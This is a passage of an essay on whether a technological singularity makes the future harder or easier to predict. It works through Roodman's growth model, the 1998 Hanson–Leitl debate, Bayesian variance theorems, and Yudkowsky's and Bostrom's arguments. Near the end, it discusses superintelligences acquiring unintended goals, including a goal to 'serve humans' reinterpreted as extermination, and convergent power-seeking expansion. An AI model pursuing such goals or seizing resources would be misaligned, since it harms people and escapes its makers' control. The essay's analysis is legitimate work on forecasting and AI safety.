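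Roodman gives the 2047 figure a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range is the statistical error in his estimate of the median, not the span of years in which the explosion would probably happen. The possible dates would still be spread out even if he knew every constant in the equation exactly.

The choice of data matters at least as much. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series, which differ in whether they include rough estimates back to a million BCE and whether they use yearly or ten-yearly figures after 1950. The median explosion years were 2041, 2047, 2060 and 2073. When he fitted the model to population instead, the median was 2175.

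### How the spread of dates changes

Roodman's formulas also answer the question that the first table left open, which is how quickly uncertainty about the date shrinks. The trick is to replace output Y with X = Y^(−B). As output goes to infinity, X goes to zero, so the explosion is the moment when X hits zero. If we set depreciation to zero, his equation becomes

dX = c·dt + √(2aX)·dW

where a and c are constants made from s, B and σ.

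This equation looks the same at every scale. If we multiply X by ten and also stretch time by ten, we get the same equation back. So if X is ten times as far from zero, every possible waiting time is ten times as long, with the same probability as before. The waiting time T is therefore today's X multiplied by a random factor that doesn't depend on today's X. Roodman's formula for the probability of explosion gives the factor exactly:

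T = Y₀^(−B) ÷ (a·G)

Here G is a random number from a gamma distribution, a standard bell-like curve for positive quantities. With Roodman's preferred estimates, G has a median of about 23.4 and falls between 17.8 and 30.2 in 80% of cases. In 2019, Y₀^(−B) ÷ a is 651 years. Dividing by 23.4 gives a median wait of 28 years, or until 2047, which matches Roodman's date.

Dividing by 30.2 and 17.8 instead gives the 10th and 90th percentiles, about 22 and 37 years. So if his estimates are right, there is an 80% chance that the explosion comes between about 2041 and 2056.

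These percentiles are always 0.78 and 1.32 times the median wait. The 80% range is therefore 15 years wide when the median wait is 28 years, 5.4 years wide when it is ten years, and about six and a half months wide when it is one year. The range shrinks toward zero in proportion to the median wait. If we divide time into equal short periods, the entropy of the forecast falls by about one bit each time the median wait halves.

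Leaving out depreciation moves the 2047 date by only a few days. It matters much more for someone in 10,000 BCE, whose median would fall in the fourth century without it. With depreciation included, that person's 80% range runs from roughly 1300 BCE to 5800 CE. Uncertainty about timing has therefore fallen from seven thousand years to fifteen.

In this model, however, only growth in output brings the explosion closer. If output stood still for ten years, the median date would move ten years later, and the forecaster would have learned nothing about when the explosion will come. If a catastrophe halved output, the median wait and the range would both grow by 47%.

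Roodman's median explosion year was 2031 when he ended his data in 2000, and 2047 when he used data to 2019. Over those 19 years, the median wait fell only from 31 years to 28. He also tried an older series of output estimates by the economist Brad De Long, which gave a median of 2022 with data ending in 2000. The fitted equation predicts growth of about 7% a year at the 2019 level of output, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. Random shocks could explain a gap of that size in one year, but a run of such years is harder to explain, and Roodman's own checks show that recent growth has been slower than the model predicts.

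### How the spread of output changes

Most people care less about the date than about what the world will be like before and after it. This model uses output to represent the state of the world.

The usual measures of dispersion don't work in these models. If output has any chance of reaching infinity by a given date, its average for that date is infinite and its variance has no finite value. This is true of every future date in Roodman's model, because the random factor can make the wait for the explosion as short as you like. In 2019 the model's chance of an explosion within a year was less than 1 in 10^200, but that was enough to make expected output for 2020 infinite. Even if the histories that have exploded are left out, the average is still infinite when B is below 1, because so many of the others are close to exploding.

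So we can't use the variance to judge whether the future is getting harder to predict, because it was already infinite in 10,000 BCE. Percentiles are more informative. The table gives the model's forecasts for output ten years ahead, as a multiple of current output, at different distances from the explosion. The forecasts assume that Roodman's preferred estimates are exact and that depreciation is zero.

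| Median wait until the explosion | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 years | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 20 years | 1.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| 15 years | 2.4 | 7.2 | about 50 |
| 12 years | 4.0 | 25 | infinite |
| 10 years | 8.3 | infinite | infinite |

At a distance of 28 years, the 90th percentile is about three times the 10th. At 15 years it is more than 20 times the 10th, and soon afterwards it has no upper limit. On this fixed-distance question, uncertainty does grow as the explosion approaches, and at an increasing rate.

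By contrast, uncertainty about output on a fixed date shrinks as the date approaches, as long as the date comes before the explosion. In 2019, the 90th percentile for output in 2039 was about sixty times the 10th. If the median wait for the explosion then shortened by a year every year, the ratio would fall to about eight in 2029 and three and a half in 2034, because the time left until 2039 would shrink proportionally faster than the median wait.

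For dates well after the median explosion date, the model's percentiles show little spread. In 2019 the model gave a 96% chance that output would already be infinite by 2060, so nearly every percentile for 2060 was infinite. The spread was narrower for 2060 than for 2039, but that doesn't mean a forecaster in 2019 should have been more certain about 2060. The formula stops describing an economy once output is infinite, and a real world that had gone through such a change could take many forms that the model can't distinguish. The model supports growing uncertainty about the years just before the explosion, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the years after it.

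### Does growth really work like this?

All of this assumes that the hyperbolic pattern continues. The most obvious reason to doubt it is that nothing physical can be infinite. The economy runs on energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and both flows are limited.

Roodman accepts this, but he thinks it settles less than it seems to. The calculation reaches infinity partly because it treats growth as a smooth process in which every gain feeds back into the economy instantly. Real investment takes time, so a more realistic calculation would never reach infinity, though it could still reach enormous numbers. On the smooth curve he fits to the data, output is $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and rises about sixtyfold in the next eleven months. A physical limit rules out the end of that curve, but output might still follow much of the middle.

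The objection that new ideas are getting harder to find has more bearing on the next few decades. Roodman discusses work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that returns to research have been falling for most of a century. Growth can still accelerate as returns fall if the economy puts more and more into research. Roodman describes the difficulty with an exponent, which is zero when past advances make later ones neither easier nor harder. He gets roughly −3 by adapting Bloom's method to American data, which means that when the level of technology doubles, each further dollar of research adds only an eighth as much as before. In his illustrative economy, explosive growth remains possible down to −9.

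I don't find this fully reassuring for the explosion, and Roodman's own account shows why.

The result holds only if every input to production grows when output grows, and people are an input. For most of history, richer societies had more surviving children. Now they have fewer children, which is why the population forecast failed. For growth to explode anyway, something the economy can make more of would have to replace human labor. Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate.

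The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI could play that part. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that the idea of machines rapidly improving themselves far beyond human intelligence depends on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't adequately supported. He also cites physical limits and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Two of his other points apply even if research effort grows very fast. First, if progress needs several things at once, such as better programs, more chips and slow experiments, the slowest becomes a bottleneck. Second, computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance at tasks such as chess has improved roughly linearly. More hardware might therefore bring much smaller gains in intelligence than a hyperbolic model requires.

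Given these points, anyone who wants to extend a curve fitted to the last twelve thousand years through the next thirty has to justify doing so. An explosion is still possible, because a bottleneck can go away, for example if machines learn to run the experiments.

Growth models that reach infinity also add uncertainty about which model is right. Roodman's percentiles leave this out because they are calculated assuming his equation has the right form. Suppose a forecaster can't decide between his smooth curve and steady growth of 3% a year from 2019. The curve gives four times as much output as steady growth for 2037, and about 190 times as much for the start of 2046. If she is still undecided when those years are close, her doubt about which model is right will matter far more than the random shocks in either.

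### Infinity as a sign of instability

Following the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, Roodman treats an infinity in a model, such as his own result of infinite output in 2047, as a sign that the model is being used outside the conditions it was built for and that some factor it ignores is about to become important. He doesn't take the result as a forecast, but he does conclude from the mathematics that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable.

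In one of his simulations, two economies have the same rules and the same population, but one starts with 0.3% more technology, capital and education. The slightly richer economy stagnates for a very long time and then explodes around 1800, while the other sinks into permanent poverty. The tiny difference at the start determines which economy explodes thousands of years later. Once the richer economy is well clear of the threshold, small differences affect when it explodes but no longer whether it does.

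In another simulation, Roodman adds natural resources that renew slowly and that economic activity uses up. Output accelerates as before, and for a while the extra resources bring the explosion forward. Then, as growth takes off, the resources collapse and output falls to zero. Someone who tracked only output would see it rising faster and faster right up to the collapse, and couldn't tell from those figures whether an explosion or a collapse was coming.

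## The reply that evidence reduces uncertainty

In July 1998 Eugene Leitl and Robin Hanson argued about this on the Extropians mailing list, whose subscribers hoped technology would let people overcome their biological limits. Another subscriber, Dan Clemmensen, had written that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, as long as the laws of physics allowed it. Leitl agreed, and Hanson asked him whether he really meant that a forecast of 2098 made in 1998 would, on average, be no more accurate than one made in 1898.

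Leitl's answer, which Hanson quoted in his next reply, was "Essentially, yes." Leitl thought that if 2098 lay beyond the singularity, a forecaster could safely exclude only what physics forbids, and that we know too little physics to exclude much on that basis.

A few days later Leitl added that prediction gets harder as we near the singularity. Hanson replied that a prediction made at time A about a later time B gets harder as the gap between them grows, whatever the two dates are. Leitl seemed to be claiming something much stronger, that a special date S between A and B adds its own difficulty. Leitl's only argument was that the "bandwidth of possible developments suddenly explodes", and Hanson asked why it should.

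Leitl claimed that a century of evidence had not improved forecasts of 2098, and also that forecasting gets worse as the singularity approaches. The truth of the second claim depends on whether the question has a fixed date. If it does, a theorem supports Hanson.

### The theorem

Let X be a quantity on a fixed date, such as the world's population in 2098, and let I be everything a forecaster will learn between now and some later time. Her best estimate now is the mean, E[X]. Her later estimate, m, will be E[X|I], the mean given what she has learned. Her present error is then the sum of two parts:

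X − E[X] = (X − m) + (m − E[X])

The first bracket is the error she will still make after seeing the evidence. The second is how far she will have changed her mind. Now square both sides and take the average. The cross term, 2(X − m)(m − E[X]), averages to zero, because once she has the evidence, m − E[X] is a fixed number and her remaining errors above and below m balance out. What remains is

Var(X) = E[Var(X|I)] + Var(E[X|I])

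A forecaster's variance today equals the variance she expects to have left after seeing the evidence, plus the variance of her future best estimate. A variance can't be negative, so the variance she expects to have left can't be larger than today's.

Entropy obeys a matching inequality, H(X|I) ≤ H(X), where H(X|I) is the entropy she expects to have left. If p is the old probability of an answer and q is the new one, the expected fall in entropy is the average, over all the evidence she might see, of

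Σ q log₂(q/p)

This sum is never negative. For every positive z, ln z ≤ z − 1. Substituting z = p/q gives Σ q ln(q/p) ≥ Σ q − Σ p. The right side is at least zero because the q's add up to 1 and the p's add up to at most 1. Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't change the sign.

Both proofs hold whatever happens between the forecast and its date. Even if a war or a singularity comes before 2098, a forecaster has no reason to expect that learning more will make her less certain about that year.

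But the theorem allows the fall in uncertainty to be zero, and Leitl's "Essentially, yes" amounts to saying that it was. If nothing that people learned between 1898 and 1998 bears on the world after a singularity, then forecasts of that world didn't improve. Whether they learned anything relevant depends on the evidence, and Hanson argued that they had. He thought the best experts on banking already knew things that would help to forecast banking after the singularity. Because insight into so broad a subject accumulates gradually, he saw no point beyond which we know nothing. Leitl objected that there might be no banking by then. He would rather have asked a biologist who studies food webs, but expected even that forecast to be totally unreliable. Clemmensen conceded that better physics let people in 1998 rule out more, and that the curve leading to a singularity had been much harder to see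 in 1898.

Hanson's rule about distance is partly a theorem and partly a rule of thumb. If B stays fixed and A moves closer to it, uncertainty falls on average. If A stays fixed and B moves further away, uncertainty usually rises, but it doesn't have to. For example, it's harder to predict how warm a cup of coffee will be in ten minutes than how warm it will be tomorrow, when it will have reached room temperature. Similarly, if the world settled down after the transition, its distant future might be easier to predict than its near future.

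### From uncertainty to accuracy

Hanson's claim was about accuracy, and scoring rules connect it to the theorem about how widely probabilities are spread. A scoring rule calculates a forecaster's penalty from the probability she stated and what happened. The quadratic rule squares the difference between her probability and the result, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she gives an event a 10% chance, her penalty is 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. By her own probabilities, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which is the variance of a yes-or-no question with a 10% chance of yes.

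Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's penalty is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the true answer, so her expected penalty is the entropy of her probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define a family of uncertainty measures in this way, by choosing how surprising an event of each probability is and averaging that surprise. So for a forecaster whose probabilities are sound, lower uncertainty on average means smaller errors on average.

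Hanson applied this idea to six questions about his ancestor's descendants in 2098, including how many there would be, how much they would weigh and what religion most would have. He wrote that if he was rational, any difference between his probabilities and the ancestor's should make his forecasts better. Even if his distribution was broader, he was "more likely to assign a higher probability to the right answer".

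Taken literally, this isn't quite right. Suppose the ancestor gives an event a 10% chance and Hanson, who knows more, gives it 20%. By Hanson's own estimate, there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen, in which case he will have put 80% on the truth and the ancestor 90%. He is still right to prefer his forecast, because by his own probabilities he expects a quadratic penalty of 0.16 for himself and 0.17 for the ancestor. He will probably score slightly worse than the ancestor but might score much better. Averaged over all the evidence that might have come in during the century, the later forecaster does put more probability on the truth.

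A broader distribution can be much better than a narrower one. In the first section's example of four ordinary worlds and 1,024 strange ones, suppose a forecaster in 1898 gives the strange worlds a total probability of 1% and a forecaster in 1998 gives them 50%, with each dividing the probability evenly within each group. The entropy rises from 2.2 bits to 7. But if one of the strange worlds is the true one, the second forecaster gave it a probability of about 0.05%, fifty times the first forecaster's 0.001%.

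Clemmensen called Hanson's point "True, but not very helpful". He wrote that someone like Mark Twain in 1898 would have considered only human futures, and that doing better than Twain didn't help anyone choose among the nonhuman ones. Leitl thought the distinction had no practical use. A probability of 0.05% is too small to plan around, but the forecaster in 1998 has also learned that the chance of a strange world is one in two, and that could affect what she saves for, insures against or researches.

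### What an average can hide

Suppose a forecaster gives the transition a 10% chance of coming by a certain date. Over the next few years, evidence will either raise that chance to 50% or lower it to zero. She gives the rise a one-in-five chance, since a fifth of 50% is 10%. Her variance is now 0.09. It will become 0.25 if the chance rises and zero if it falls, which averages to 0.05. She therefore expects to become more certain, as the theorem requires.

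But if the transition is coming, she becomes less certain. Every history in which it arrives passes through the 50% stage, because the other evidence would have ruled it out. So everyone who lives through a transition in this example finds that uncertainty grew as it approached. The theorem still holds because uncertainty falls in the histories where the evidence rules the transition out, which compensates for the rise. The best defence of Leitl's claim on a fixed-date question is probably that the future does get harder to predict if the transition is coming. Even in those histories, the forecasts improve, since the forecaster's quadratic penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.25.

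Uncertainty can also rise several times in a row. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election only if he avoids gaffes until polling day. If he has three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe in each, an observer's probability that he will win starts at one in eight. After each of the first two weeks without a gaffe, it doubles, to one in four and then one in two, while the variance of the outcome rises from 0.11 to 0.19 to 0.25. The variance falls to zero only after the last week. A transition that needed three breakthroughs in succession, each with an even chance of success, would follow the same path, with uncertainty highest just before it came.

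The fall in a rational forecaster's uncertainty limits how much she can change her mind. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, on average, the squared changes in her probability add up to exactly the fall in her variance. In the 10% example, her probability rises by 40 points one time in five and otherwise falls by 10. The average squared change is 0.04, and her variance falls from 0.09 to an average of 0.05. Someone whose probabilities swing for years without getting closer to certainty is therefore probably reacting to noise. The test doesn't work on a forecaster who reports only an expected date for the transition, because large swings in that date may be rational if the possible dates are far enough apart.

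### What the special date adds

The theorem compares what a forecaster knows at two different times about the same quantity. A fixed-distance question is about a different quantity each year, and the theorem does not determine which of these quantities is harder to predict, so Hanson's special date S can matter for such questions.

In a simple example, a quantity changes at random each year, independently of other years. The change has a variance of 1 in an ordinary year and 50 in 2040, when everyone knows the transition will come. Because the changes are independent, their variances add up, which gives the table below.

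| Variance of the forecast, at the end of | 2000 | 2020 | 2030 | 2039 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the end of 2050 (fixed-date) | 99 | 79 | 69 | 60 | 10 |
| For ten years ahead (fixed-distance) | 10 | 10 | 59 | 59 | 10 |

Uncertainty about 2050 falls every year, and falls most when the transition is over. Uncertainty about ten years ahead is low until 2040 comes within range, then jumps nearly sixfold and stays at that level until the transition has passed. The transition adds a large amount of uncertainty to every forecast that reaches across it, and forecasts of 2050 included that amount from the start. Leitl's phrase "shrinking window of predictability" fits the bottom row, where someone who can tolerate a variance of 10 can forecast ten years ahead in 2020 but only one year ahead at the end of 2038.

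### When the list of answers changes

The theorem assumes that the forecaster's list of possible answers never changes. Leitl's reply to Hanson's six questions was mostly a joke, but it challenged that assumption. Asked how old the descendants would be when they died, he wrote "Death? What's that?" He also wasn't sure that "distance" or "religion" would mean anything by 2098. If he was right, a probability distribution over ages at death or religions would not include the true answer.

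Ordinary Bayesian updating shifts probability among possibilities a person has already thought of, but it has no rule for adding a new one. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed such a rule in 2013 and named it reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, someone who discovers a new possibility gives it probability by lowering the probabilities of the old ones while keeping their ratios the same.

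Suppose a forecaster in 1898 thinks the world could be in any of four equally likely states in 2098. She then learns that machines might one day think, and gives that possibility a probability of 20%. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the other four fall from 25% to 20% each, and her entropy rises from 2 bits to 2.32. This rise needn't be offset by a fall in some other history, because she hadn't thought of the possibility and so couldn't have included it in her expectations. A long run of such discoveries could make the future look steadily more uncertain to someone who reasons well throughout.

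A forecaster can partly protect herself by including "something else" in her list of outcomes. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) gives the example of someone drawing a ball from an urn, who assigns probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to some new colour. She draws a green ball. She keeps her probabilities for red and blue, and splits the remaining 1/4 into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for colours she still hasn't seen. Her entropy rises from 1.5 bits to 1.7. If she keeps using the old list of red, blue and "something else", it stays at 1.5. The theorem therefore still applies to the coarse list, but she can't use that list to decide what to prepare for.

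New ideas can also remove old possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) extends the rule to cover this. Its example is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for a difference in the speed of light in two directions and found none. The result counted heavily against the theory that a substance called aether fills space, and it prompted work that led to special relativity, a theory no one had considered before. Such a discovery could leave a forecaster with more or less uncertainty.

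Some philosophers doubt that the ratios should always stay the same. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that a new idea can change how someone understands the old possibilities and how they relate to each other, so nobody can say in general which beliefs it should leave unchanged. For example, a forecaster in 1898 might think a crowded world in 2098 twice as likely as an empty one. If she then thinks of machines that can do every job, she may have less reason to expect large families, and the ratio should change. Schipper defends the rule for many purposes but finds it less plausible for transformative discoveries than for modest ones, and the arrival of machines smarter than people would be extremely transformative. He also shows that even a tiny doubt about their original probabilities can lead someone to break the rule.

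### When the forecaster is mistaken or hasn't finished thinking

Unlike real people, the forecaster in the theorem has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs. Someone in 1959 might have had all the population figures that von Foerster and his colleagues used without noticing that a hyperbolic curve fitted them. If she had then done the algebra, her forecast for 2026 would have become much wider, although she had learned nothing new about the world. The same thing happens when people find a mistake in an argument that had made them confident. The theorem doesn't rule out such surprises, and it gives no estimate of how often to expect them.

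The proof also requires that she can't predict which way her own best estimate will move. Most Bayesians think this holds for any rational person, since someone who expected to raise her estimate tomorrow should raise it today. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues instead that a rational person can foresee which way her beliefs will move. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the orthodox view against him.

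Mistaken probabilities probably matter most in practice. The forecaster in the 10% example expects her variance to fall because she thinks alarming evidence will turn up only one time in five. If it actually turns up four times in five, her variance afterwards will average 0.20, more than twice the 0.09 she began with. If this happened across many questions, the future would seem to be getting harder to predict.

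But if alarming evidence comes four times in five, and the transition follows half of those times and never otherwise, its true chance was 40% from the start. A well-informed forecaster would have begun with a variance of 0.24 and seen it fall to 0.20 on average. The first forecaster became less certain because the evidence corrected her overconfidence. So when forecasters report growing uncertainty about a fixed date, they may have been too sure before.

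Checks on real forecasts suggest that people don't fully meet the theorem's conditions even on everyday questions. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal once rapid changes that looked like trading noise were removed. People who bet on sport get results within hours and can learn from thousands of earlier matches. Forecasters of superintelligence have no earlier transitions to learn from, so there is less reason to trust their starting probabilities. *Divisible Updating*, a paper on the mathematics of belief revision, notes that Bayesian beliefs reliably converge on the truth when the model behind them is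 correctly specified.

### When nothing happens

Each year provides at least one piece of evidence about the transition, which is whether it has happened. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with a puzzle about this evidence. Suppose that each decade, as technology improves, someone raises her probability that a takeoff (a rapid rise of AI past human abilities) will happen within the next ten years. If decades pass without a takeoff, should she at some point start lowering that probability?

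An early reply compared the problem to a search for something that may not exist. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, had worked out the mathematics of such searches. There is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of them. After i empty drawers, with n drawers in all and a starting probability of L₀, the two probabilities of interest are

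in the desk at all: L₀(n − i) ÷ (n − iL₀)

in the next drawer: L₀ ÷ (n − iL₀)

After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both are 33%. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might call between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist was rightly less confident that the call would come, but also rightly more nervous about putting another bottle of flies to sleep, in case the call came while he was examining them.

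In the LessWrong discussion, the drawers stand for years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a takeoff is possible, and that if it is, it is equally likely to come in any year from 2000 to 2100. The middle column of the table gives the chance that it will ever come, and the formulas also give the chance that it will come in the next ten years.

| If it hasn't come by | Chance that it ever will | Chance within ten years |
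|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 90% | 9% |
| 2011 | 89% | 10% |
| 2050 | 82% | 16% |
| 2090 | 47% | 47% |
| 2095 | 31% | 31% |
| 2099 | 8% | 8% |

The turning point in this example is therefore 2090. Until then, each year without a takeoff makes an eventual takeoff slightly less likely but a takeoff in the coming years more likely. Anyone who is certain that the transition will come between two dates, like the forecaster with the range 2031 to 2050, stays certain until the range ends, and only the chance that it will come in the next few years changes.

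As years pass without a takeoff, her uncertainty about whether one will ever come also rises, from 0.47 bits in 2000 to 1 bit in about 2089, before falling to zero in 2100. The theorem permits this rise because a takeoff might have come instead, which would have reduced her uncertainty to zero.

The answer depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. The contributors also tried a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. By 2070, the chance that a takeoff would ever come was down to 17%, compared with 73% when every year was equally likely, because most of the likely years had passed without one. They then tried an exponential distribution, in which a takeoff, if one is possible, has the same chance of coming each year however long people have waited. With an average wait of fifty years, the chance that it will ever come is still 69% in 2070, but the chance that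 it will come within the next ten years falls from the start, from 16% in 2000 to 14% in 2050. Someone who holds this view should become less worried with each quiet year, whereas someone who thinks that several steps must first be completed in sequence should become more worried for a long time before becoming less so. With five such steps and the same average total wait, the ten-year chance climbs from under 1% in 2000 to nearly 30% in the mid-2050s before it falls.

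These calculations use only the fact that a takeoff hasn't happened yet. One contributor listed what AI could already do in 2011, such as play chess, recognise pedestrians and translate speech, and doubted that any of it was much evidence about the chance of explosive self-improvement. If that is right, the absence of a takeoff so far is nearly all the evidence there is. But it is weak evidence, so other evidence doesn't have to be strong to outweigh it. In the table, fifty years without a takeoff only halve the odds that one will ever come, from 9 to 1 down to 4.5 to 1. A single observation that was twice as likely if a takeoff is possible as if it isn't would bring the odds back to 9 to 1.

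## The case that superintelligence makes some outcomes easier to predict

A very capable agent makes the results it pursues more likely. Anyone who knows the agent's goals can therefore predict those results without knowing how the agent will achieve them.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. If there are twenty junctions and he thinks the three options equally likely at each, he has 20 × log₂ 3, or 31.7 bits, of uncertainty about the route. If he is 99% sure of reaching the airport, he has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether they will arrive. He can predict the destination because he knows that his friend wants him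 to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, and he could do so without knowing where the journey starts.

Yudkowsky's other example is chess. He is too weak a player to tell the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from those of an ordinary grandmaster, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is therefore about who would win a game between them, rather than about any particular move.

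The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, uses an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to show how someone can be sure of the result without being sure which moves a smarter machine will make.

A chess player is playing against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves she writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty and she has no idea which is best, she can give each 5%. A second opponent, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to her probabilities. So in any position, she has the same expectations about either opponent's next move. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

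This looks inconsistent, because the probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If those probabilities are the same for both opponents, each game has the same probability against either one, and so the opponent's total chance of winning is also the same. Someone with unlimited time to calculate would have to expect the same result against both. But a real player can't follow her probabilities through to the end of every possible game. She gives each move 5% because she can't work out which one is best, and she believes Deep Blue can.

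A corridor with ten pairs of doors illustrates this. In each pair, one door leads on and the other leads to a dead end. An observer who doesn't know which is which gives each door a 50% chance of being chosen, whether the person walking is a guide who knows the way or a stranger who tosses a coin. She is sure that the guide will get through, but she gives the stranger one chance in 1,024 (2¹⁰). The guide's choices depend on facts about the building that she lacks, while the stranger's depend only on the coin. In chess, the facts she lacks follow from rules she already knows, so the difference between the two opponents would disappear if she could calculate far enough. According to Arbital, Vingean uncertainty should therefore break down in very simple games where we already know the best play.

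A surprising move should also shift the player's forecast in opposite directions, depending on her opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than she expected, and her position is worse than she thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably drawn a bad one, and she can expect to win sooner.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's posts doubted that only intelligence makes outcomes predictable when the steps are not. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that you can also predict that you will beat an opponent who moves completely at random. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether gravity was a genius, since a pinball bounces unpredictably but always ends up in the hole. Another replied that if you know the odds of each bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. With Kasparov, the odds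 of each move aren't enough, and you also have to know that he is trying to win.

Someone else compared the driver to a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely far ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. The comparison also suggests how more capable agents could make outcomes easier to predict. A weak heating system lets the room get colder on a very cold night, but a powerful one keeps it at 20°C. If a superintelligence could correct for droughts, wars and inventions in the same way, they would no longer make the outcome uncertain.

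A forecaster rarely knows enough to use this argument outside chess. She knows a chess program's goal, and as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, even a novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. In the wider world, an AI's actions aren't limited to a known set of moves, and she may not know its goal. The argument also requires one side to be stronger. If two equally good programs play each other, their skill doesn't help her predict which will win.

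### A short list of futures

Ten years earlier, in Hanson's 1998 debate, Bostrom had proposed a way to deal with unknown goals. He argued that people will build the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what they value. A superintelligence would then keep its most basic values, because intelligence alone gives a mind no reason to rebel against them, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit them. So perhaps we only need to predict what its makers will value.

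Bostrom suggested listing the values that many of the most influential people might plausibly hold at the time. Each value has an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. His track hypothesis is that once events start moving towards an attractor, they keep going until they reach it.

If the list has eight equally likely values, a forecaster has 3 bits of uncertainty about where the world will end up, however many routes lead there. She would have more uncertainty, 4 bits, about four unrelated elections that each had two equally likely outcomes.

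The list is this short only if the makers get what they intend. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious mistake, which could lead to any of 1,024 unintended values with equal probability. The forecaster's uncertainty is then

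H(0.3) + 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.0 bits

which is twice what it was.

In the same debate, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect such mistakes. The terms in a goal that programmers impose on an AI can take on new meanings. The goal "serve humans" fails if "humans" can include robots or "serve" can include exterminating people. At the time, he thought programmers should avoid imposing goals at all, and he answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. His airport example, from ten years later, is much closer to Bostrom's view.

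A superintelligence's values might also change by design, if its makers build it to keep thinking about ethics and act on its conclusions. The list would then have to include conclusions that nobody has reached yet.

A forecaster who knew the right value might still be unable to say what the world would look like. Bostrom's example was a universe that contains as much pleasure as possible. It is hard to calculate which physical structures would achieve that, and someone who managed it still wouldn't know what the experiences felt like. Bostrom accepted that in this sense posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But the forecaster would still know a great deal, because she could rule out nearly every future in which people go on living roughly as they do now.

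### What almost any goal requires

Some predictions don't depend on which value a superintelligence ends up pursuing. Bostrom was fairly confident that it would colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. More matter and energy would be useful whether it wanted to make pleasure, park benches or most other things.

This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to use the same means. Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty illustrates it with a giant alien machine. If we found superconducting cables inside, we could guess that they carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. We may therefore be more confident about an agent's strategy than about its goal.

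Suppose that seven of the eight values on the forecaster's list require as much matter and energy as possible, and that the eighth requires only enough to maintain one garden. She still has 3 bits of uncertainty about the goal, but she is 87.5% sure that the agent will expand, which leaves 0.54 bits of uncertainty about whether it will.

Expanding into space might also take relatively little energy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, estimates the energy needed to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. The sun probably gives off that much in minutes or hours.

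The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also took part in the 1998 debate, doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily want to take over. He wrote that very intelligent people often don't seek power, and that "Feynman never ran for President". People and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what we mean by dominant, and machines might similarly want things that we don't compete for. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular superintelligence will expand, but a weaker reason to doubt that expansion will happen at all. If there are many such systems, one that wants to expand may be enough, unless the others stop it.

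The apparent absence of aliens is another reason for caution. Vinge had suggested that we see no signs of them because advanced civilisations are too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, since he expected such civilisations to expand in a predictable way. But the sky appears empty, so either they are extremely rare or most of them don't expand as he predicted.

### Limits on every mind

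Nielsen was more confident in predictions about what a superintelligence won't be able to do. Under special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so physicists have good reason to think that nobody will ever do it. If the first starship leaves Earth in 2100, then, it won't reach a star 100 light years away before 2200. We can predict that today without knowing who or what will build the ship.

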